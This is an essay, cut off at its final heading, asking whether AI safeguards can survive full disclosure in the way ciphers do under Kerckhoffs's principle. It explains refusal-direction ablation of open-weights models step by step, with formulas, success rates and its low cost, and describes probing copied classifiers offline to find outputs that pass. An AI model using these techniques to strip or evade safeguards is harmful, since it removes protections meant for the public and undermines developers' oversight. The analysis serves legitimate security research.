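# Kerckhoffs's principle and whether AI safeguards can survive full disclosure

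## Kerckhoffs's principle and the AI safeguards it is applied to

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designing ciphers, the procedures that make readable messages unreadable. A cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a small random secret that its users can easily replace. Most civilian cryptography follows this rule. The full designs of the ciphers that protect bank cards and web traffic are public, but people without the key still cannot read the messages.

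Companies that develop AI models build safeguards to stop people from using the models to cause harm, and some users work hard to get round them. A good cipher survives full disclosure, meaning that it stays secure even when everything about it except the key is public. It is much less clear whether an AI safeguard could survive full disclosure, because it is not obvious that the safeguard has a key.

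### Six rules for a telegraph cipher

Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. By then, armies had begun to send orders by telegraph and needed to keep interceptors from reading them. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), a long article for a French military journal, Kerckhoffs complained that French scholars were recommending ciphers that a practised codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He described a Sunday during the Russo-Turkish War when an enciphered dispatch reached the war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer deciphered the dispatch within a few hours.

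An army's cipher, in his view, had to meet harder conditions than one that a few people use for a short while. Scattered commanders cannot change their arrangements whenever they like, and they should carry nothing that would help an enemy who captured them. He set six rules:

1. The system must be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not depend on secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.
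3. Correspondents must be able to pass on the key and remember it without written notes, and to change or modify it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, with no mental strain and no long list of rules.

The second rule is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. By "secrecy" he meant the physical part of the system (the tables, code dictionaries and machines), not the key. He objected on practical grounds to the code dictionary that the French army used in his day. If every officer who needed the book had a copy, the enemy might capture one in any engagement, but if copies were scarce, only the commanders-in-chief could write in cipher. He noted that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard had stolen the cipher of the French general Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza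 and Lérida. An Austrian colonel, Fleissner, had improved the grille, a metal plate with holes through which the writer scatters the letters of a message over a page. Kerckhoffs ruled out the new version for war, even though it seemed undecipherable, because it worked only as long as the enemy did not have it.

Nobody disputed the last three rules, but the first three had opponents. They argued, with some reason, that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher needs to hold out only that long, and changing the key would protect later messages. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Also, once the enemy has solved one dispatch, he can immediately read every other dispatch in the same key. Kerckhoffs considered it essential that an army be able to change keys,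 but thought it would be wrong to count on doing so through all the upsets of a long campaign.

That power is in the third rule, which has had less attention than the second. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to a reprint of the English translation, that people often forget the clause about replacing the key. This clause makes the second rule bearable, because an army that loses its cipher machine still has a secret key and can make a new one if the key is lost. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, concludes from the two rules together that any security system should have as few secrets as possible and be able to replace them easily.

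### Shannon's enemy and open design

The American mathematician Claude Shannon put the principle into mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, T₁ to Tₘ. Each key *i* has some probability of being used and selects the transformation Tᵢ, which turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each key, but not which key was chosen.

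Shannon defended the assumption that the enemy knows the system, even though codebreakers often do not know what kind of cipher they are looking at. He argued that his theory already covers such ignorance. If a codebreaker thinks that any of three types of cipher might be in use, the choice of type becomes the first part of the key. Hiding the design therefore adds only a little security, since three candidate designs of similar size give the attacker about three times as many possibilities to search, while a few more letters of key would give thousands of times as many. Shannon also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and in the long run realistic, because a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out.

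Under the same theory, a system with only one key has no secrecy. The enemy knows the family of transformations, and because it has only one member, he can apply its inverse to whatever he intercepts and learn as much as the rightful reader. All of a cipher's secrecy comes from the other keys the sender might have used. An AI safeguard that works the same way for everybody and contains no random secret looks at first sight uncomfortably like this one-key case.

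Shannon wrote about messages, but in 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the same idea to shared computers, where the problem is to control who may read or change what. One of their eight principles for building such controls was "open design". They argued that a protection mechanism should rely on attackers lacking specific keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than the design itself. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is good enough for their purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. Their work is a closer precedent for AI than Shannon's, because an AI safeguard also controls what a person may get out of a machine.

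### What a key buys

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the best example of this arithmetic. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed the cipher, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose it in 2000 through an open competition. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) lays out every step of the procedure, with worked examples, so an attacker can read exactly how it works. Mouha (2021), in *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, lists web browsers, Wi-Fi, mobile networks and bank cards among the uses of AES and adds that virtually all modern 64-bit processors have built-in instructions for it.

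What the documents do not contain is anybody's key. In the smallest version, AES-128, the key is a string of 128 bits, each of them 0 or 1, so the number of possible keys is

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Suppose an attacker has a machine that tests a trillion (10¹²) keys every second. Trying every possible key would take 3.4 × 10²⁶ seconds, or roughly 10¹⁹ years, which is several hundred million times the age of the universe. On average the attacker would find the key halfway through, after about 5 × 10¹⁸ years. The same machine could try all 456,976 four-letter passwords in less than a microsecond.

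This is why a cipher's design can be published. Publication saves the attacker the one-time work of figuring out the design, but it does not shorten the search for the key. If a key leaks, its owner generates another 128 random bits and keeps using the same cipher.

The calculation assumes that the attacker has no shortcut, and a large number of keys does not guarantee that. The old cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, and the machine above would need some 13 million years to try them all. Kerckhoffs solved an example on paper in a few lines, working from an eight-word French sentence with the spaces left in. The most common character was *b*, so he took it to stand for *e*. The only three-letter French word he could find that begins and ends with *e* was *été*, which gave him *t*, and the rest followed. Shannon later calculated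 that about 30 letters of English are enough to pin down a single solution to such a cipher. The number of keys sets only the maximum work an attacker could have to do. For most ciphers, the only way to learn how much of that work can be avoided is to try to break them.

Codebreakers have tried hard to break AES. The best attack on the full AES-128 in Mouha's survey takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key. If trying every key took 10¹⁹ years, this attack would take two or three times 10¹⁸, and it would need an enormous supply of text in both plain and enciphered form. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds. An attack on a cut-down version with seven rounds takes 2⁹⁹ steps, which is still far too many to carry out.

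None of this proves that no shortcut exists. Such proofs do exist for some ciphers. Kerckhoffs believed that a system in enemy hands could never be mathematically undecipherable, but Shannon showed that it can be if there are at least as many possible keys as possible messages. In practice, users would have to supply new key as fast as they write, which is too much trouble for nearly every purpose. Users of other ciphers rely on the fact that past attacks have failed, and a new attack could succeed. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had been there from the start. The companies did not name the algorithms, so we cannot tell from the announcement whether AES is affected. But the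 discoveries show that a shortcut can go unnoticed even in cryptography that many people depend on.

### One request, several safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI also said that they were strengthening the safeguards around their models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If someone asks a model for working code to break the encryption on a bank's web traffic, for example, what happens depends on where the model runs and what safeguards its developer has put in place.

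To run a language model, software converts the request into numbers and combines them with the model's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, learned in training. This calculation gives a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Because the weights determine what the model computes, anyone who has a copy of them has, for most purposes, a copy of the model.

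The weights of a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers that the provider controls. Users send requests to those servers and receive only the answers. The provider can check both, keep records, close a user's account, or quickly replace the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weights model, such as one in Meta's Llama series, run them on their own hardware, and change them. The developer then never sees the requests and cannot recall the copies.

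Refusal training changes a model's weights. After the model has learned to write fluent text, its developer trains it further on harmful requests, rewarding or demonstrating answers that decline them. Each round shifts the weights slightly, until the model is far more likely to answer a request for code to break a bank's encryption with an opening such as "I can't help with that" than with a line of code. The tendency to refuse is spread through the same weights that produce the model's grammar and its knowledge of cryptography, so the model does not look up forbidden subjects in a list.

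A hosted model and an open-weights model with the same refusal training will at first give the same refusal. The hosted model's user can then only reword the request and try again, while the open-weights model's user can also edit the weights that produced the refusal, because they are stored on the user's own disk.

A classifier is a separate model that reads the request, the answer or both, and estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the provider's software blocks the exchange. A classifier on incoming text would probably stop the plain request about the bank before it reached the main model. A cleverer user might present the task as an exercise in number theory. The first classifier could let that through and the main model could start to answer, but a second classifier on the outgoing text would then examine the attack code itself.

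This arrangement depends on the provider running the machines. A developer can publish a classifier alongside an open-weights model, and many users who want a safe product will switch it on, but the person who wants to attack the bank will leave it off.

Full disclosure therefore means something different for each kind of safeguard. Refusal training in an open-weights model is already largely disclosed, because the safeguard consists of weights and the weights are public. For the classifiers around a hosted model, full disclosure is a hypothetical in which an attacker has obtained the classifier's weights, its threshold and any instructions it follows. Neither safeguard has an obvious counterpart to the 128 random bits of a cryptographic key. Providers do hold secrets, from login passwords to the weights of hosted models, but a secret can serve as a key only if it is small, random and easy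 to replace.

### What the principle leaves open

People often shorten Kerckhoffs's principle to "no security through obscurity", where obscurity means that attackers do not know how a system works. The slogan is stricter than the principle, which allows designers to keep a method secret as long as they design it as if it were public. Governments often keep the ciphers for their classified traffic secret, and they comply with the principle as long as those ciphers would remain secure if they leaked.

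Kerckhoffs wanted more openness than his principle required. He urged the war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a cipher that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He thought officers who had studied codebreaking would stop making the mistakes that reveal the key of even a good cipher. A designer can accept the principle without accepting this argument for the benefits of openness or the later one about outside review.

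The principle also permits obscurity as an extra layer. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that some of their colleagues, especially those used to military work, would have kept a mechanism's design secret even though they agreed that its security must not depend on attackers' ignorance. A hidden design makes an attack harder, and an intruder who has to work by trial and error is more likely to get caught. The principle concerns designs and doesn't settle whether to publish attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI did not violate it when they withheld the methods they had used to find the weaknesses in deployed cryptography.

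A government can keep a cipher secret without violating Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as the cipher would stay secure if an enemy learned how it worked. Likewise, an AI company that declines to describe its classifiers violates the principle only if they would stop working once attackers had the description.

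## What makes a secret a key

To publish everything about a safeguard except the key, a company would first have to decide which of its secrets is the key. Candidates may include staff passwords, the score at which a classifier blocks a request, the classifier's training examples, or the weights themselves. Most of these would help an attacker, but that alone does not make them keys.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem for an older kind of attack. It is a guide to testing defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system go wrong, such as malware altered slightly so that a detector passes it as harmless. Researchers had quickly broken most published defenses, and Carlini and colleagues attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing them. They told designers to follow Kerckhoffs's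 principle. A designer may still hold back a small amount of information but has to justify doing so, and an acceptable secret generally has at least two properties. Its owner can efficiently generate a new one if the old one leaks, and an attacker who can query the system cannot extract any information about it.

Cryptographic keys have three more properties that matter just as much. Together these make five conditions:

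1. The owner can replace the secret quickly and cheaply.
2. Querying the system does not reveal it.
3. It is small.
4. The owner picks it at random from a set too large to search.
5. It is independent of the design, so studying the system or others like it does not help anyone guess it.

### Secrets that fail

An unpublished algorithm fails the first condition. The GSM standard for mobile phones, which European networks adopted in 1991, encrypted calls with two secret ciphers, A5/1 and A5/2. According to Rutgers University lecture notes on cryptography, researchers worked out both designs from the software in the phones and published them in 1999. A5/2 was so weak that an eavesdropper could break it in real time, and practical attacks on A5/1 followed within a few years. A stronger cipher became standard in 2002, but most networks kept A5/1 as the default for well over a decade because replacing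 it meant upgrading every handset and base station.

An algorithm is neither small nor chosen at random. Designers build ciphers from a common stock of operations, so a codebreaker who knows other ciphers can make reasonable guesses about a hidden one. Secrecy protected the GSM designs for eight years, but it can also discourage people who would report a flaw. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which hidden systems are harder to examine and criminals usually gain more from a flaw than honest researchers do. In that model, when enough people are searching, a criminal is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a hidden system than in an open one.

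Carlini and colleagues give a fixed vector of random noise as an example of a bad secret. The defender adds this list of numbers to every output of a classifier. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph scores of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox, and the secret vector is (0.04, −0.03, −0.01). Users see 0.74, 0.17 and 0.09. An attacker who knows everything about the system except the vector can recover it with a single query by running the undefended classifier on the same photograph and subtracting its scores from the ones they were shown. The secret is small, random, unrelated to the design and instantly replaceable, but replacing it doesn't help because one more query reveals the new vector.

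If the defender draws new noise for every query, the same subtraction gives the attacker a value that the system has already discarded. Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of secret as long as the attacker is assumed to know the noise's distribution. The noise also meets the other conditions, and its size hardly matters because nobody has to store or deliver it. The defense may still be weak, because an attacker does not need to know the noise if they can find an input that fools the classifier whatever the noise is. The old substitution cipher had a similar weakness. Its scrambled alphabet meets most of the conditions, yet Kerckhoffs did not have to search for it. The five conditions establish only whether a secret could serve as a key, so researchers have to attack the system to find out whether its security depends on that secret.

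Passwords show why the fourth condition requires both randomness and a large set. There are about 4 × 10²² strings of sixteen lowercase letters, and a machine that tests a trillion a second would need nearly 1,400 years to try them all. If the user instead joins two words from a dictionary of 100,000 eight-letter words, the password is just as long, but there are only ten billion such pairs, and the machine can try them all in a hundredth of a second.

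The set of possible secrets must also be larger if an attacker can test guesses faster. A bank card's four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, but it works reasonably well because the bank blocks the card after a few wrong tries. If a thief could test codes at home, he could quickly try them all. Every wrong guess also rules out one candidate, so no password strictly meets Carlini and colleagues' condition that queries reveal nothing. This makes no practical difference with 2¹²⁸ candidates, but with only 10,000 the owner has to keep control of the machine that checks the guesses.

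A secret can look random and still fail the fifth condition. A router maker might compute each factory password by a fixed formula from the name the router broadcasts. Every password would be different, but anyone who bought one router and worked out the formula could calculate the rest. A classifier's weights raise a similar worry. Nobody could guess them, but they come from a training procedure and a set of examples. An attacker who trains a similar classifier on similar examples may get one that makes many of the same mistakes, and can then look for those mistakes without ever seeing the original.

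The one-time pad meets every condition except smallness, and it shows what a bulky key costs. The sender turns the message into digits and adds a string of random digits of the same length, and the receiver subtracts the same string. This is the perfectly secret kind of cipher that Shannon described, but only if nobody uses the string again. If two messages M₁ and M₂ share the key K, an eavesdropper can subtract one cryptogram from the other:

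(M₁ + K) − (M₂ + K) = M₁ − M₂.

The key has dropped out, and what remains is a mixture of two messages, which still has the patterns of both.

Soviet intelligence used such pads during the Second World War. A history from the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, says that the company producing them printed about 35,000 pages of duplicate key under pressure from the German advance on Moscow. In October 1943 an American team under Lieutenant Richard Hallock found signs that some key had been used twice. A year later Genevieve Feinstein realised that the messages contained groups of key in the clear. If two messages had the same group in the right position, they had been encrypted with the same key. The project, later known as Venona, helped to expose the spies Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross. Light Blue Touchpaper (2018), the blog of Cambridge University's security researchers,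 suggests that the Soviets may have thought it safe enough to use a pad twice. Under either explanation they were economising on key because it was hard to supply, which nobody needs to do with a 128-bit key.

### The attacker who owns the player

DVD copy protection used small keys, which were cryptographic in the sense that a cipher used them. The film studios were reluctant to sell digital films that buyers could copy perfectly, so in 1996 the electronics and computer industries developed the Content Scramble System (CSS) for them. *Universal v Corley* (2001), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on a program that defeated CSS, describes how the studios licensed "player keys" to manufacturers, who had to keep them confidential.

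Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, explained how a player used its keys. Each disc had its own disk key and carried 409 copies of it, each encrypted with a different player key. The player used one of its own keys to decrypt one copy, then used the disk key to decrypt a further key, which unscrambled the film.

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to take apart a licensed software player and extract its keys. Their program, DeCSS, let users unscramble a film and copy it to a hard disk, and hundreds of websites were soon offering it. Widescreen Review reported that the player, made by Xing Technologies, contained an unencrypted key, from which the group could work out up to 170 others. The studios could have dropped the Xing key from future discs, but the other keys would still have worked, and the Xing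 key would still have unlocked every disc already sold.

Some of these troubles came from bad cryptography. A CSS key had 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possibilities, so the machine that tests a trillion keys a second could try them all in about one second. Stevenson found a shortcut that took about 2²⁵ steps, or 34 million, and recovered a disk key in under 18 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. The attack did not need a player key. Each disc carried a value that players used to check that they had unlocked the disk key correctly, and an attacker could test guesses against the same value.

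A better cipher would have removed those weaknesses, but Schneier (1999) argued in *DVD Encryption Broken* that the scheme would have failed anyway. A player has to unscramble the film to show it. At that point the key, the algorithm and the film are all inside the buyer's computer, and a good enough programmer can extract any of them. The system protecting the next generation of discs was a fair test of this argument, because it used AES with 128-bit keys and let the studios revoke leaked keys. Attackers still extracted keys from software players, and they found new ones after the first revocations.

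Doctorow (2004), in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, distinguished ordinary encryption from copy protection by who takes part. (DRM, or digital rights management, is the industry's name for technical limits on what buyers can do with films, music and software.) An ordinary cipher involves a sender, a receiver and an attacker, and the attacker may have everything except the key. Copy protection involves only a seller and a buyer, and the buyer is also the attacker. The seller has to supply the scrambled film, the cipher and the key, because the disc would not play without them. Doctorow's follow-up, *DRM talk for HP research* (2005), compares this with sending a credit-card number to an online store. Encryption protects the number on its way to the store but does not control what the store does with it afterwards.

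Doctorow overstated how quickly such systems fail when he said that attackers break them in minutes or days and only rarely in months. CSS discs went on sale in 1997, about two years before DeCSS. Schneier also allowed an exception for tamperproof hardware that both unscrambled and displayed the film, because an attacker could not look inside it, but he thought such hardware was largely a myth. Schneier (2006) later pointed out that the person holding a device can learn the secrets inside by measuring its timing, power use and radiation.

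A defense that delays attackers for several years can still fail against all of them at once. Each burglar has to pick a lock himself, but after one programmer has defeated a copy-protection scheme, other people only have to download the program. Doctorow used this point against the claim that copy protection needs to stop only ordinary users, since an ordinary user who can search the web does not have to break anything.

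Someone who downloads an open-weights model is in much the same position as the buyer of a DVD. They need the weights to get any answer, so the developer has to hand over the safeguard along with the model. If the model also needed a secret key to answer, the developer would have to supply that too.

A hosted model's provider can keep a secret on its own servers, as a bank does when it checks a card's code. But the person who receives the model's answer may be the person the safeguard is meant to stop, and the provider cannot take back an answer it has sent.

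### Four degrees of disclosure

Carlini and colleagues distinguish what an attacker knows from what an attacker can do. An attacker's knowledge may be limited to the answers to a few queries, may include the training data, or may extend to every weight in the model. As for what attackers can do, most work on adversarial examples lets them change only the input. Carlini and colleagues exclude attackers who alter the weights, because no defense of the kind they were studying could be expected to stop them. A study of AI safeguards has to include these attackers, since anyone can edit an open-weights model. It is therefore useful to separate four degrees of disclosure:

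1. The method. The attacker knows what kind of safeguard it is and how it works in general.
2. The rules, data and thresholds. The attacker also has the policy on what to block, the training examples, and the score at which the safeguard acts.
3. The weights as something to read. The attacker has a copy of the safeguard to study and test, but still has to get past the provider's copy to reach the main model.
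4. The weights as something to run and edit. The attacker operates the protected model itself and can change or remove its safeguard.

In the earlier example of a request for code to break a bank's encryption, suppose a classifier checks every answer. An attacker who knows only the method knows that disguising the question is not enough, because the answer has to look harmless too. If they also have the rules and the training examples, they can look for subjects the rules leave out, or train an imitation of the classifier to practise on.

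Attackers who have the classifier's weights don't need an imitation of it. They can write 100,000 versions of the attack code in different disguises, run them all through their own copy overnight, and see which score below the threshold. The next day they can try to get the hosted model to answer in one of the disguises that passed. Without the weights, they would have to experiment on the provider's servers, and the provider might close their account after the tenth blocked answer.

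At the fourth degree the attacker does not need a disguise, because they can leave the classifier switched off.

AES has no trained weights, but it passes the equivalent of all four degrees because it remains secure even though anyone can run or modify a copy. Modifying a copy produces a different cipher, which doesn't help an attacker read other people's messages, because the senders encrypted those on their own machines with a key the attacker doesn't have. An attacker who edits an open-weights model, however, gets responses from the edited copy.

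## What removing the refusal direction shows about refusal training

Anyone can edit an open-weights model, but for a long time it was not obvious which of its billions of weights to change. People who wanted a model that never refused usually trained it further on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) presented a shorter method. In each of the 13 chat models studied, refusal depended on a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. With that direction removed, the models answered many of the harmful requests they had previously declined, and their other abilities barely changed.

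The developers of all 13 models had already published the weights, so the researchers only had to work out what some of those numbers did, without stealing or guessing anything. Their experiment is therefore a fair test of whether refusal training has anything that could serve as a key.

### Finding the direction

A language model splits a prompt into short fragments and represents each one by a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. Activations change with the prompt, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed. Each of the model's few dozen layers adds to the numbers in these lists. After the last layer, the model uses the last fragment's list to calculate which fragment should come next.

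A list of three numbers can describe a point in a room, and a list of several thousand can describe a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers had already found that some properties of a text correspond to directions in this space. For example, the activations for a cheerful sentence tend to lie further along one direction than those for a gloomy one. Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that corresponded to refusal.

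They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions, taken from public test sets, and 128 harmless ones, such as a question about how many hours a person should sleep. They recorded the activations at the point where the model had processed the instruction and was about to answer. Then they averaged the lists for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average for harmful prompts) − (average for harmless prompts).

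Prompts differ in subject, length and wording, but most of those differences cancel out over 128 examples. The subtraction leaves mainly what the harmful prompts have in common and the harmless ones lack. It gives a different r at each layer because the activations change from layer to layer. The researchers used a second, smaller set of prompts to pick the r that controlled refusal best while disturbing the model's other behaviour least.

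Suppose that each list had only three numbers, and that the averages were (4, 5, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1, 1) for harmless ones. Then

r = (4, 5, 1) − (1, 1, 1) = (3, 4, 0).

The length of r is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by the length gives an arrow of length 1 that points the same way, written r̂:

r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

This is the toy model's refusal direction. The third number was the same in both averages, so it does not contribute to the direction.

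### Taking it out

Ablation removes the part of a list of activations that lies along the refusal direction and leaves the rest alone. If x is the list before the change and x′ the list after it, the formula is

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx).

The term r̂ᵀx is a single number that measures how far x extends in the direction r̂. To calculate it, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. For x = (2, 1, 3),

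r̂ᵀx = (0.6 × 2) + (0.8 × 1) + (0 × 3) = 2.

Multiplying r̂ by 2 gives (1.2, 1.6, 0), and subtracting this from x leaves

x′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3).

Measuring x′ along r̂ gives (0.6 × 0.8) − (0.8 × 0.6) = 0, so nothing is left in that direction, while the third number is still 3.

The same ablation moves the average harmful prompt and the average harmless prompt, (4, 5, 1) and (1, 1, 1), to the same point, (0.16, −0.12, 1). They were 5 units apart before, so the later layers can no longer separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by their averages.

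A difference between averages might only reflect the subject matter of harmful prompts, so Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction affects refusal by removing it and by adding it. When they removed it at every layer, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When they added r to the activations for harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga could be dangerous. In the toy model, adding r moves a typical harmless prompt from (1, 1, 1) to (4, 5, 1), the average for harmful prompts.

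The change described so far has to be applied to every prompt while the model is running, but it can also be made permanently in the weights. Each layer adds to the activations a mixture of fixed lists of numbers stored in its weights, and the prompt determines only the proportions. Removing the component along r̂ from every stored list therefore removes it from any mixture of them.

Suppose a layer stores the lists (2, 1, 3) and (5, 0, 2), and that some prompt calls for two parts of the first and one part of the second. The layer adds (9, 2, 8) to the activations. Ablation would turn that into (4.8, −3.6, 8). Alternatively, we can ablate the stored lists beforehand, which gives (0.8, −0.6, 3) and (3.2, −2.4, 2). Two parts of the first and one of the second now make (4.8, −3.6, 8) straight away. With W for the stored lists, the permanent edit is

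W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW.

Arditi and colleagues prove that making this edit everywhere the model writes to its activations is equivalent to ablating the direction at every step. The edited model is an ordinary set of weights, the same size as before. A person can download and use it without knowing that anyone has changed it or how.

### Thirteen models

The refusal direction appeared in all 13 models, which came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters (weights). Some had learned to refuse by imitating good answers, and others from comparisons between better and worse answers.

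Arditi and colleagues compared the edit with other attacks using HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with a classifier that judges whether an answer complies. They tested six of the altered models on 159 of these requests, with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before the user's first message. The table gives attack success rates, the share of requests each model complied with.

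| Model | Untouched, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models but a large one for the Llama-2 models. The middle column alone could suggest that Llama-2 70B had resisted the attack. The wording of the prompts doesn't seem to explain the difference between the model families. Llama-2's system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's contains almost no instructions, but when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's prompt to the altered Qwen 7B, it still complied with 75.5% of the requests. They suspect that the Llama-2 models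 respond more strongly to standing instructions of any kind.

For an open-weights model, the right-hand column is the one that matters, because the operator supplies the system prompt, and an operator who wants harmful answers will leave it out. Llama-2 7B's 22.6% applies only to an attacker who edits the model's weights but keeps the developer's system prompt.

The edit also compared well with attacks that work through the prompt. In the best of these, the attacker searches for a string of odd-looking characters that makes the model comply when added to the end of a request. On Qwen 7B this succeeded with 79.5% of requests, almost the same as the edit. On Llama-2 7B, with the system prompt in place, it succeeded with 34.5%, more than the edit. But the attacker has to repeat the search for every new request, whereas the edit only has to be made once.

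Some attacks typed into a prompt may work by suppressing the same refusal direction that an operator can delete. Arditi and colleagues examined one such string on the smallest Qwen model and found that it suppressed this direction, so that harmful requests produced activations much like those for harmless ones. The string shifted the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each part of the prompt affects the calculation, away from the request and onto itself. This evidence comes from only one string and one model.

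### The cost to the model and to the attacker

Removing the refusal direction would be of little use to an attacker if it left the model confused, so Arditi and colleagues gave the altered models several ordinary tests. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects, compared with 79.9 before the change. It scored 90.8 on a set of primary-school mathematics problems, compared with 91.2 before. Most of the other models' scores also changed by less than the margin of error. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose mathematics score fell from 48.1 to 41.8.

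All 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people to repeat false beliefs. Llama-3 70B fell from 61.8 to 59.5, and the smaller Yi model lost nearly six points. The researchers point out that many of the questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, where a good answer is close to a refusal. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unaltered Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, and the altered version answered differently. Besides removing refusals, the edit evidently makes the model less likely to contradict the user.

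Removing a model's refusals also does not give it knowledge it lacked. When the researchers asked the altered Gemma 7B how to make a bomb, it listed baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are roughly the ingredients of a bath bomb and useless to a bomber. The researchers used a second measure of harmful content partly because of cases like this, since counting phrases such as "I'm sorry" would have scored the answer as a successful attack.

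Removing the refusal direction from a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5 in computing. Unlike further training, the edit needs no examples of harmful answers.

Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for models they had not tested, especially larger ones and the leading companies' proprietary models. Their method for finding the direction relied on rules of thumb and was probably not the best available, so they described the work as an existence proof. They considered each of their measures of the models' general quality flawed in some way. They named the direction for what it does but did not know what it means. It might represent something like harm or danger, or nothing that has a name in English.

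There is now less reason to doubt that the result holds for newer models, at least open-weights ones. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, Apple, 2026) repeated the ablation on seven models from the later Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 families. On average, it succeeded with about 92% of harmful requests and lowered MMLU scores by 0.3 points. The paper also found that refusal can depend on parts of a model as small as a single neuron. Other researchers have described a more complicated geometry than a single direction, but the simple attack still works on many models. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on a hosted model such as Claude, because they have no access to its activations.

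### Five conditions

The refusal direction is the closest thing to a key that anyone has found in these models. It is a short list of numbers that the model's refusals depend on, and a person who has it can defeat the safeguard. That makes it a natural candidate to test against the five conditions for a key.

The refusal direction easily meets the condition on size. In a large model, it consists of a few thousand numbers, while the whole model has tens of billions of weights. It is bigger than a 128-bit key but fits in a file smaller than a photograph.

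The refusal direction is a by-product of training rather than something chosen at random, and the developers of the 13 models probably did not know it was there. An attacker can find it by running 256 prompts, taking two averages and subtracting one from the other. Unlike an attacker facing AES, this attacker does not have to guess, so it doesn't matter that a space with thousands of dimensions contains far more distinct directions than anyone could try.

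The refusal direction is not independent of the design, because anyone with the weights can calculate it, just as anyone who knew the fixed formula could calculate the router passwords. Each model has its own direction, but the method for finding it worked on models from several companies in the United States and China, so an attacker who has practised on an older model knows how to start on a new one.

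Using the system also reveals the secret. The refusal direction can be removed by subtraction, as the fixed vector of noise was. It is even more exposed, because the operator of an open-weights model can read the activations from their own computer's memory without inferring anything from the outputs.

The remaining option is to replace the direction by training a new version of the model in which refusal depends on a different one. Copies that people have already downloaded would not change, and removing the old direction would still disable refusal in all of them. The DVD studios could at least leave a compromised player key off future discs, but a new refusal direction becomes public as soon as the developer releases the weights that contain it.

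The direction therefore meets one condition out of five. Hiding it, perhaps by training the model so that the two averages no longer reveal it, would not make refusals secure, because an attacker can remove them without knowing the direction. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a survey of altered models, describes two earlier experiments that did this through further training. In one, a team stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. In the other, 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card were enough to make a Llama 2 model comply with nearly every request it had previously refused. Neither team needed to find the direction, so the security of refusal training does not depend on keeping it secret.

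### What the operator already has

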